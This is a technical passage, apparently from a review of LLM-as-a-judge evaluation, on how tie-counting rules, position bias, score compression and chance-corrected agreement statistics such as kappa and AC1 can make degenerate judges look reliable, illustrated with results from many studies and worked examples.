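The rule gives the same label to three different outcomes: a tie in both orders, a tie in one order only, and the same slot twice. The recorded tie rate is therefore 1 minus the share of pairs with a stable winner. Applying the rule to two of Zarei and colleagues' judges, with an "Equal" option and the article shown first, gives:

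| Outcome over the two orders | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 30.2% | 48.2% |
| Same slot wins twice | 69.7% | 12.8% |
| Tie in one order only | 0.1% | 26.4% |
| Tie in both orders | 0% | 12.6% |
| Recorded as a tie under the rule | 69.8% | 51.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the "Equal" option on one pair out of 1,200, but the rule would record ties on more than two-thirds of pairs. That would make it appear more inclined to tie than GPT-5-mini, which actually declared ties. Adding the option also seems to have strengthened DeepSeek's preference for the first slot, which it chose on 75.6% of calls without the option and 84.5% with it.

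Swap consistency has to be calculated before the rule is applied, because the rule gives each pair one verdict based on both orders. After that, exchanging the answers only exchanges the two calls, so any judge that repeats its verdicts will score 100%, including the always-first judge.

Other methods that combine the two orders have the same effect. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, compared single calls with TrustJudge's method of adding up probabilities over both orders. Single calls conflicted on 42% of pairs for a Qwen judge and 17% for a Gemma judge. Aggregation reduced both figures to zero, as it would for any judge. The evidence that combining the orders helped is the rise in accuracy, from 67.5% to 82.6% for Qwen and from 78.8% to 82.3% for Gemma.

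### Verdicts created by the reading method

The way a pipeline reads a judge's output can also create conflicts. To save money, some evaluators take the verdict from the probabilities of the first token instead of letting the judge write its response. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this on 924 pairs where the judge did not open with a verdict. When the answers were swapped, the first-token verdict reversed on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish. A rule that counts conflicts as ties would therefore record nearly twice as many ties for the same judge and answers. An accuracy check would probably miss this, because the reading method changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions.

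Unreadable outputs are another possible source of false ties, but five pipelines that describe their handling of such outputs all avoid recording them as ties:

- Zheng and colleagues count format errors in a separate column.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of repeated verdicts, excluded an item that its parser could not read on any of ten runs.
- Example code from Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, labels unreadable output "invalid", separately from "tie". It also assigns a score of 0, which could still affect an average.
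- Feng, Meng and colleagues treat invalid output as a fourth kind of verdict. Their voting rule then abstains if invalid outputs are the most common verdict, just as it does for ties, so a report that gives only the abstention rate would mix the two.
- Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a debate between judges in which the software replaced any unreadable first-round verdict with A.

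The last of these can make a judge appear to always choose the first answer. A model that never produced a readable verdict would get A on every first-round call and pass every retest. In later rounds, the software kept the previous verdict if it couldn't read the new one. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points over the first round, but some of that gain could have come from replacing default verdicts with real ones. The software had saved neither the raw responses nor a record of which ones it failed to read. Yang and colleagues call the result suggestive and recommend that evaluators report how often parsing succeeds, what happens when it fails and how they handle ties.

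### High retest scores alongside slot preferences

Norman and colleagues measured how often these two properties occur together in real judges. In a study from June 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three labelled benchmarks, all at temperature 0. For the retest, they repeated each request three to five times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that equals 1 when all the repeats match. They define position bias as

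$$\left|P(\text{A wins}) - 0.5\right|,$$

calculated over both orders, with A as the first slot. An even split gives 0, and the always-first judge gives 0.5.

The two judges with the highest retest scores in the study also had the two largest position biases. Qwen 3 8B had a retest score of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a retest score of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. High repeatability doesn't always come with a strong slot preference, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a retest score of 0.977 and a bias of only 0.038.

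The formula doesn't specify how to count ties, and the choice can completely change the result. If a judge ties on 40% of calls and splits the rest evenly between the slots, the first slot wins 30% of all calls. Keeping ties in the denominator gives a bias of 0.2, even though the judge has no slot preference, while dropping them gives 0. A judge that picks the first slot on half its calls and ties on the other half never picks the second slot, but its bias is 0 if ties are kept and 0.5 if they are dropped.

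Without ties, position bias can't be more than half the share of pairs where the verdict reverses when the answers are swapped, because every stable pair contributes one win to each slot. Qwen 3 8B reversed on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, which would limit its bias to about 0.095, half the reported value. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed their limit. Ties could be responsible, or the two measures may come from different runs or calculations. The comparison between judges is probably more reliable than the exact size of each bias.

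A judge's position bias can also be small when the slot determines many of its verdicts. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. These nearly cancel, so its position bias would be 0.005, even though swapping the order changed which summary it preferred on 23.7% of pairs.

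### Whether the judge follows the slot or its label

Norman and colleagues' formula uses an absolute value, so it also hides which slot the judge prefers. Gondara and colleagues keep the direction. They convert verdicts to numbers from +2, "A much better", to −2, "B much better", and take half the sum of the verdicts from the two orders as the slot bias:

$$b = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} + v_{\text{rev}}}{2}.$$

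A judge that always answers "A much better" has a $b$ of 2. DeepSeek's average $b$ was −0.33, a small bias towards the second slot, and its verdicts still tracked quality. The verdicts of another judge, Nemotron, mostly reflected a preference for the first slot.

The slot a judge prefers can depend on where the prompt places the article. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the second slot in both orders of the summaries on 25.5% of pairs when the article came last, but on only 1.0% when it came first. A fixed preference for the letter A couldn't produce this reversal.

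Labels influence some judges. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each of 80 questions and tested whether judges preferred a position or a name. With the default prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs and never favoured the second. After they renamed the assistants, it favoured the first on 11.2% and the second on 28.7%. They concluded that Claude-v1 was biased towards the name "Assistant A". A swap test that moves the answers but always labels the first one A can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the label.

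### Position ties in four-call votes

Taking more votes doesn't remove the problem. In August 2026, Feng, Meng and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT with four calls per vote. For each vote, they drew two differently worded prompts and used each with the answers in both orders. An answer won only if it was the single most common verdict. When each answer received two of the four verdicts, neither won, and they called this a pure tie.

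Four patterns lead to a pure tie. The counts below are for Qwen and come from 3,200 votes at each temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is:

| Pattern | What the four calls chose | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-position tie | The first slot every time | 357 | 905 |
| Second-position tie | The second slot every time | 29 | 4 |
| Prompt tie | One answer under one prompt, the other answer under the other | 100 | 1 |
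| Mixed tie | The first slot under one prompt, the second under the other | 115 | 19 |
| All pure ties | | 601 | 929 |

At temperature 0, 97% of the pure ties occurred because the judge chose the first slot four times. None of the calls in these votes returned a tie. If order had no effect, the two kinds of position tie together would be about as common as mixed ties, but there were 909 position ties and 19 mixed ties. Gemma showed the same pattern, with 233 first-position ties out of 250.

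Feng, Meng and colleagues made this count after seeing the data. The first answer also always carried the label A, so the preference could be for the letter rather than the position. They then ran a planned test at temperature 1 on 120 of the questions from that count, telling Qwen that the better candidate was usually B. First-position ties fell from 11.0% of votes to 4.2%, and second-position ties rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. This is good evidence that a preference for a slot or its label causes the ties. Telling Gemma that the better candidate was usually A shifted its ties in the expected direction, but the confidence interval included zero.

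A judge that sees a difference between the answers can still produce a position tie. Suppose it picks the correct answer every time that answer comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 60%. In a four-call vote, the correct answer comes first twice and gets both of those votes, so it wins if it gets at least one of the other two. The chance of that is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. In the other 64% of cases, the judge picks the first answer on all four calls and the vote is tied. A judge with the same 60% average but no slot preference would tie in 35% of cases and pick the correct answer in 48%.

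Position ties are still more likely when the judge sees little difference between the answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen's tie rate by 36.8 percentage points on questions where it had at most a slight preference, but by only 0.7 points where it clearly preferred the correct answer. Zarei and colleagues also suspect that judges rely on position when quality is hard to distinguish, but their evidence is weaker because the summaries in reversed pairs were barely more similar than those in stable pairs.

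Lowering the temperature also made Qwen look much more consistent on a retest. On 40 questions, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%. But pure ties rose from 19.1% to 38.8% of votes, and the share of verdicts that reversed when the order was swapped hardly changed, with systematic reversals mostly replacing random ones.

How these ties were counted affected the conclusion about accuracy. Lowering the temperature changed Qwen's accuracy by −1.9 percentage points when ties counted as abstentions, and by +8.0 points when a coin toss broke each tie. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the 9.8-point difference between the two rules is statistically clear. The difference is exactly half the increase in pure ties, because a coin toss picks the correct answer half the time.

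### Judges that nearly always pass or fail

A pass-or-fail judge is similarly degenerate if it gives every answer the same mark. Like the always-7 judge, an always-pass judge has a flip rate of 0 and ties on every pair when the evaluator turns its marks into comparisons, so it passes all three tests. A constant label is harder to catch in pass-or-fail judging than in pairwise judging, where the always-first judge at least fails the raw swap test.

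The transitivity test has no power if the judge marks each answer once and reuses the mark. Passes rank above fails, and answers with the same mark tie, so the comparisons always fit a ranking. This is true whether the judge marks carefully, gives every answer the same mark or marks by coin toss.

A judge that only nearly always passes answers also does well on a retest. If it ignores the answers and passes each with probability $p$, two marks for the same answer agree with probability

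$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If a judge passes answers at random 95% of the time, two of its marks will match 90.5% of the time. At a pass rate of 99%, they will match 98.0% of the time. The other tests become stricter if new marks are collected for every comparison. The judge with a 95% pass rate would then have a swap consistency of 82% and fail the transitivity test on 25% of triples. At a 99% pass rate, swap consistency would rise to 96% and transitivity failures would fall to 6%. The judge therefore looks more consistent as it gets closer to always giving the same label.

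The same formula gives a rough check on real judges. In Gondara and colleagues' accept-or-reject format, two randomly drawn answers received the same mark 50–58% of the time, which implies acceptance rates between 30% and 70%. None of their three judges came close to always giving the same label. But a judge that marked by coin toss would also fall in this range, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the marks depended on the answers.

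## Hedged and compressed scores

Like a pass-or-fail judge, a judge that gives each answer a numerical score passes the transitivity test automatically if the evaluator reuses its scores. It also passes the swap test, because each request contains a single answer and there is no order to swap.

Only the retest can fail, and a judge can make it easier to pass by clustering its scores on a few values.

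### Why compressed scores repeat more often

Take ten answers whose true quality runs from 1 to 10. Each time a judge reads an answer, its impression $x$ is equally likely to be correct, one point too low or one point too high. Two judges form impressions in this way but report them differently:

- The wide judge reports $x$ itself, except that it reports 0 as 1 and 11 as 10.
- The compressed judge stays close to 7. It reports $7 + (x-5.5)/4$, rounded to a whole number, so impressions up to 3 become 6, impressions from 4 to 7 become 7, and higher ones become 8.

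| Measure | Wide judge | Compressed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on a retest | 38% | 82% |
| Pairs with equal scores | 7% | 29% |
| Pairs in the correct order | 91% | 71% |
| Best answer alone at the top | 52% | 0% |

The compressed judge repeats its scores more than twice as often, but it always gives both the best and second-best answers an 8, so it can never tell them apart. If it shrank each score's distance from 7 to a twentieth instead of a quarter, it would give every answer a 7 and repeat that score on every retest.

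Compression helps here because it shrinks the noise along with the differences in quality. If the noise entered after compression, as a random point added to or taken from the final score, two scores for the same answer would match only a third of the time. The intraclass correlation, which compares noise with the spread between answers, would be slightly lower for the compressed judge than for the wide one.

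Some retests also give partial credit for similar scores, which further favours compressed scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges either to mark each criterion true or false or to rate it from 0 to 10. They repeated each request five times and defined the agreement between two ratings as 1 minus a tenth of their difference. A judge that picked 6, 7 or 8 at random would average 91% agreement, compared with 50% for a true-or-false judge that tossed a coin. Ratings were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of the eight settings, but the formula could account for some of that.

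### Where real judges cluster

Several studies have found that judges avoid the ends of the scale, according to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical scoring. It adds that nearly all of this evidence comes from language tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

Some judges also favor a particular score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a preference for 4. In its experiments, changing the order of the rubric or the labels of the scores had some effect but didn't fundamentally alter the distribution of scores, except for the small model Qwen3-8B. The score attached to a reference answer had a much larger effect.

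A judge may favor certain numbers on a scale regardless of the quality of what it is scoring. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) found that Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 judges were highly sensitive to the range of scores they could give summaries. Related models had similar biases, so Fujinuma used one model to cancel out part of another's bias.

A judge's habitual score can also be at the top of the scale. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct score the reasoning that a model wrote before solving coding problems. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples, and the average was 0.990 out of 1.

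Scores might cluster because the answers are equally good, so a cluster doesn't prove compression. Equal quality seems unlikely in this case, because when the model trained on these scores wrote the reasoning for a set of test problems, only about half of the resulting programs passed. Comparing the judge's ties with trusted labels for the same answers would be a stronger test.

### Ties for the top answer

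Compression does the most damage in best-of-n selection, where a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this with GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models.

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave equal scores to about two-thirds of pairs, while the reference labels tied on only 16%. In 99% of the best-of-four choices, at least two answers shared the top score, so the system had to choose between them at random.

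The system picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. It achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. With this many ties, accuracy couldn't have been much higher. In the most favourable case, all four answers tie on half of the prompts, exactly two share the top score on most of the others, and the best answer is always among those with the top score. Accuracy would then be about 38%.

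Correlating a judge's scores with reference labels across all answers, a common check, would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47 across all answers, which many developers would accept, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so the overall correlation mostly reflected which prompts had good answers, and that doesn't help with choosing among answers to one prompt.

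### Coarse output or inability to discriminate

A judge can tie two answers because it detects no difference between them or because its scores are too coarse to express one. The earlier comparison of formats shows that GPT-5 could tell the answers apart in many of its ties. When it compared the tied answers side by side, it usually picked the better one. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, whereas a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored about 50% at every distance.

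However, this doesn't prove that GPT-5 had already detected these differences when it scored the answers separately. Some of the discrimination may come from the comparison itself, because an error or omission that is hard to spot in one answer alone may be easier to see when two answers are side by side.

Repeated scoring avoids this problem because the judge still sees one answer at a time. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. (The 31.6% above is hard to reconcile with these accuracies, so they are probably not comparable.) Finer scores removed most of the ties but improved selection only slightly, so direct comparison probably helped in ways beyond breaking ties.

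Averaging repeated scores can break ties only if the scores vary between calls. In the worked example, the compressed judge gives a mix of 6s and 7s to the answers of quality 3 and 4, and their averages are 6.33 and 6.67. It gives the two best answers the same score every time, so averaging can't separate them. If a judge's scores were perfectly consistent on retest, repeated scoring would add no information.

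The paper also rounded the scores to 20 levels, which barely changed the tie rate (65.1% before, 65.2% after). It concludes that coarse scoring isn't the whole explanation. But GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values, so rounding could change little. Testing the effect of coarseness would require finer scores.

Switching to comparisons doesn't always help either. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement when it compared all six pairs among four answers, and 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. For GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are a reason to test the full selection procedure as well as isolated pairs.

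A method can also break ties without adding any information about quality. The paper recalibrated the scores of five judges using the length of each answer. This broke ties and raised the gain from selection by 2.6 percentage points on average, but the judges' agreement with the reference about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

### Checking scores against pairwise verdicts

Since separate scores can't fail the swap or transitivity test, some evaluators compare them with the same judge's pairwise verdicts. *TrustJudge* calls the share of pairs where the two disagree the conflict ratio. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two answers, and let $C$ be 1 if the judge prefers $x$, −1 if it prefers $y$ and 0 if it declares a tie. The definition amounts to

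$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(S_x-S_y)\neq C\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. Equal scores conflict with a pairwise winner, and different scores conflict with a pairwise tie.

Checking a judge's scores against its pairwise verdicts reveals a degenerate judge only if the two conflict. The check catches a judge that gives every answer a 7 but picks winners in direct comparisons, because every such pair is a conflict. If the judge also calls every pair a tie, the scores and verdicts agree and the conflict ratio is 0.

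A judge can also do well without tying every time. Suppose it ignores the answers, ties with probability $t$ in each format and otherwise picks a winner at random. Its expected conflict ratio is

$$1-t^2-\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

This is 50% with no ties, rises to 67% when a third of verdicts are ties, and falls to about 19% when 90% are.

In the paper's test with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, replacing the single score from 1 to 5 with a probability-weighted average of scores on a 100-point scale reduced the conflict ratio from 23.32% to 14.89%. Averaging alone reduced it to 17.08%, and the 100-point scale alone reduced it to 17.94%. The judge that ignores the answers would have a conflict ratio of 23.32% at a tie rate of about 87%, and 14.89% at about 92%.

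As with the paper's gains in pairwise accuracy, random tie-breaking could explain part of this reduction, and the paper doesn't report how many of the original conflicts involved equal scores. Its comparison with human-checked scores is more informative, but the gains are small. The new scores were closer to the human-checked scores than the originals were in 51.77% of cases on a 5-point scale and 54.53% on a 100-point scale. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 5-point figure was 45.41%, so the new scores were usually further away.

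Feng and colleagues also compared separate scores with pairwise verdicts, as described earlier, averaging two scores for each answer. Agreement ranged from 77.7% for GPT-5-Chat to 46.2% for Claude-3-Haiku on SAGE-Easy, and from 41.5% for GPT-5-Chat to 20.2% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 on SAGE-Hard.

Two unrelated sets of verdicts without ties would agree on about 50% of pairs, yet all thirteen judges fell below that on SAGE-Hard, most likely because many pairs were tied in at least one format and counted as disagreements. A judge that always gives a 7 and always declares a tie would get 0% under that rule, but 100% if two ties counted as agreement. Feng and colleagues don't specify how they handled ties, so these rates can't be compared with the conflict ratio.

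### Using the mean of the score distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely score, known as the mode, but they can calculate the mean instead:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s\,p(s).$$

Suppose a judge gives answer P a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.3. For answer Q, the probabilities of a 6 and an 8 are swapped. The mode is 7 for both answers, but the mean is 7.2 for P and 6.8 for Q.

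Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives their results on RewardBench when the judges scored answers separately, without reasoning first. A tie counts as half correct.

| Judge and scale | Ties using the mode | Accuracy of the mean on those ties | Overall accuracy, mode | Overall accuracy, mean |
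|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1–9 | 17% | 72% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, 1–99 | 20% | 73% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1–9 | 35% | 69% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1–99 | 24% | 70% | 72.0% | 79.3% |

This is good evidence that the probabilities contain information about quality that the mode discards. Random tie-breaking wouldn't raise accuracy on this measure, because a tie already earns half credit. On the 9-point scale, nearly the whole gain came from breaking ties. For GPT-4o, resolving the 17% of pairs that were tied with 72% accuracy instead of 50% accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained.

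A longer scale did not stop the clustering. GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often with 99 possible scores than with 9. When Wang and colleagues rounded its mean to the nearest whole number, ties fell from 16% to 3% on the longer scale. GPT-4o's modes apparently still came from a few familiar numbers, while its probabilities shifted between them.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring left less information to recover from its score probabilities. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean's advantage over the mode shrank from 7.1 to 3.1 percentage points. A narrower distribution should also make randomly sampled scores repeat more often, so changing the prompt could improve the retest result while reducing the information available from the probabilities.

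The mean can't rescue a judge that is fully degenerate. If the probabilities are the same for every answer, so are the means.

The calculation can also compress scores. The formula in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential function to the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taken literally, on a 1–5 scale it would turn a certain 5 into about 3.5 and a certain 1 into about 2.5. The conflict ratio depends only on which score is higher, so it wouldn't reveal this compression.

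### When scores serve as training rewards

When developers use judges' scores as training rewards, ties remove part of the learning signal. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$. In its usual form, it calculates an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

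where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score $c$, then $\bar{r}=c$ and every numerator is 0. Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by 0. The group then provides no learning signal, whether the judge gave every answer full marks or none. If the reward adds the judge's score to something else, such as a test result, the constant score cancels out and only the other part affects training.

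Scores that are nearly constant can cause a different problem. If seven answers get a 7 and one gets an 8, dividing by $\sigma$ gives the last answer an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage if its score were 70, because only one answer differs from the rest. If the 8 was noise, training still treats that answer as clearly better.

Han and colleagues tested a saturated judge as part of a training reward. Their reward combined a test of the finished program with the judge's score multiplied by a measure of how much the reasoning had helped. Because 95.5% of the scores were at the maximum, multiplying by them changed very little. The trained system solved 51.5% of the coding problems, compared with 52.3% using the program test alone and 54.9% when a reward model trained to separate good and flawed reasoning replaced the judge. The judge's scores therefore added no visible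 benefit, although the difference between 51.5% and 52.3% may not be meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues measure the loss of signal with a reward tie rate, the average share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards:

$$\text{reward tie rate} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{1}{\binom{m_g}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}[r_{g,a}=r_{g,b}].$$

$G$ is the set of groups, and $m_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a group of eight has six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The group still provides a signal, because training can favour the six answers over the other two, but can't favour one of the six over another. They therefore also report the share of uniform groups, in which all the rewards are equal.

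They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using true-or-false verdicts on a list of criteria as the reward. Some changes to the judge's instructions greatly increased the number of ties. These are two of the largest increases, both with Qwen3-1.7B as the model in training:

| Judge and subject | Instructions | Reward tie rate | Uniform groups | Scores on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
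| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explain, then give a verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 and 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 and 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558 and 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547 and 0.494 |

In medicine, the tie rate doubled and more than a third of groups became uniform, yet the trained model did just as well. In science, the trained model did worse, but the ties may not be the cause, because putting all the criteria in one call also made the smaller judge more lenient and generally less accurate. The tie rates also cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, which further weakens the link to final performance.

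Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the tie rate in all eight settings. Models trained with the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The result was clearer with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, where ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons even though they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. For training, finer distinctions may sometimes be worth a small loss of accuracy.

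## Agreement statistics when verdicts hardly vary

The simplest retest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two runs return the same verdict. It is 1 for any judge that gives every item the same verdict. Researchers who study human raters noticed this problem decades ago and developed coefficients that correct raw agreement for chance. These coefficients estimate chance in very different ways, so the same near-constant judge can score almost 1 on one and about 0 on another.

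### Cohen's kappa

The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, from 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each run kept its overall mix of verdicts but the runs were otherwise unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

For the always-tie judge, $p_o$ is 1. Two unrelated runs that tie on every pair would always agree, so $p_e$ is also 1 and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Some analyses report it as 0. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, though two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. With perfect agreement, kappa can only be 1 or undefined, so the zero for the second attribute presumably stands for 0/0.

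Kappa is exactly 0 when one set of verdicts is constant and the other varies, because $p_o$ and $p_e$ are then equal. This can happen to accurate judges. Norman and colleagues note that when the standard RewardBench loader put the correct answer first on every pair, the correct label never varied and kappa fell to 0 for every judge.

Now take a judge that nearly always ties. Two runs on the same 100 pairs give these results, ignoring which answer won:

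| | Run 2: tie | Run 2: winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: tie | 96 | 2 | 98 |
| Run 1: winner | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 98 | 2 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.96. Two unrelated runs with a 98% tie rate would agree with probability $0.98^2+0.02^2=0.9608$, so kappa is $(0.96-0.9608)/(1-0.9608)$, or about −0.02.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two categories,

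$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ties averaged over both runs. In the example, $p_e$ is $2\times0.98\times0.02=0.0392$ and AC1 is $(0.96-0.0392)/(1-0.0392)$, or about 0.96.

Gwet derives the term from a model in which a rater guesses on some items and classifies the rest correctly. If at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are split, using $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all verdicts are the same. In the example, this gives guessing on about 8% of pairs and chance agreement on half of those.

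The two coefficients respond very differently to the mix of verdicts:

| Both runs tie | Both name a winner | One of each | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |
| 96 | 0 | 4 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 94 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 48 | 48 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last two rows assume that the four disagreements are split two each way. AC1 is highest for the constant judge. At 96% agreement, AC1 is higher for lopsided verdicts than for balanced ones, while kappa is lower. Kappa is also unstable when verdicts hardly vary. Changing two pairs from repeated ties to repeated winners raises it from −0.02 to 0.48.

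### The dispute over the kappa paradox

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". Gwet treats it as a defect of kappa. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree that 118 of 125 people (94.4%) have a trait and disagree on the other seven, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet also shows that if everyone in a sample has the trait, kappa is 0 however accurate the raters are.

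The same argument could defend the judge that nearly always ties. Suppose all 100 pairs are true ties, and each run wrongly names a winner on two pairs, with no pair in common between the runs. Each run is then 98% accurate, yet kappa is still −0.02. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as a possible coincidence, whereas raters classify the easy cases for good reasons and guess only on the hard ones.

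Other researchers have adopted this view. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two annotators gave the same mark on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. The researchers prefer AC2, Gwet's agreement coefficient for ordered scales. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on legal document recommendation, also argues for AC2 when one label dominates.

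Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 corrects for chance in the wrong direction. AC1 subtracts $2\pi(1-\pi)$ as chance agreement, but this is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree* if each uses a label with probability $\pi$. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises but the amount AC1 subtracts falls. In their example, two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those totals allow. They agree on 80% of items, and AC1 is 0.76, compared with a kappa of −0.11.

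The near-constant judge is in the same position. With 98 ties in each run, the two runs must agree at least 96% of the time, because they name only four winners in total and so can differ on at most four calls. A judge that ignored the answers and tied at random on 98% of calls would also get an AC1 of about 0.96, on average. Its true rate of chance agreement would be 96%, but *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term can't exceed 50%, even if some raters answer entirely at random.

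Part of the disagreement is about what reliability means. Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient similar to kappa that allows more than two runs, is 0 when observers can't distinguish between the items, according to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021). On this view, raters who always agree but never distinguish between items haven't shown that they are reliable. *Do not force agreement* (2016) rejects Krippendorff's distinction between agreement and reliability, and holds that reliability coefficients indicate agreement between raters. Kappa and alpha remain the most widely used coefficients, but *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints about their paradoxes since 2013.

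Vach and Gerke have the stronger case when an AI judge may be degenerate. Gwet's model assumes that guesses split evenly and that all other verdicts are correct, which may be reasonable for doctors diagnosing a common condition. But a judge that declares ties by default violates both assumptions, so using AC1 means assuming that the failure the evaluator is looking for is absent.

A kappa near 0 doesn't prove that a judge is degenerate either, because the 98% accurate judge gets the same table. It means only that the two runs give no evidence that the repeated verdicts depend on the pair. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha because some of its safety criteria produce almost nothing but "no". Publishing the full table of verdicts would be even better.

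In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two annotators compared 100 pairs of answers with the same conclusion and main evidence, where one answer was only slightly more specific. They agreed on 96% of pairs, and AC1 was 0.958, the same as for the near-constant judge. Both preferred the more specific answer on only one pair. On another 100 pairs, where one answer left out a necessary step, both preferred the complete answer on 91. The difference between these counts is evidence that the annotators could distinguish between answers, which the AC1 of 0.958 couldn't provide.

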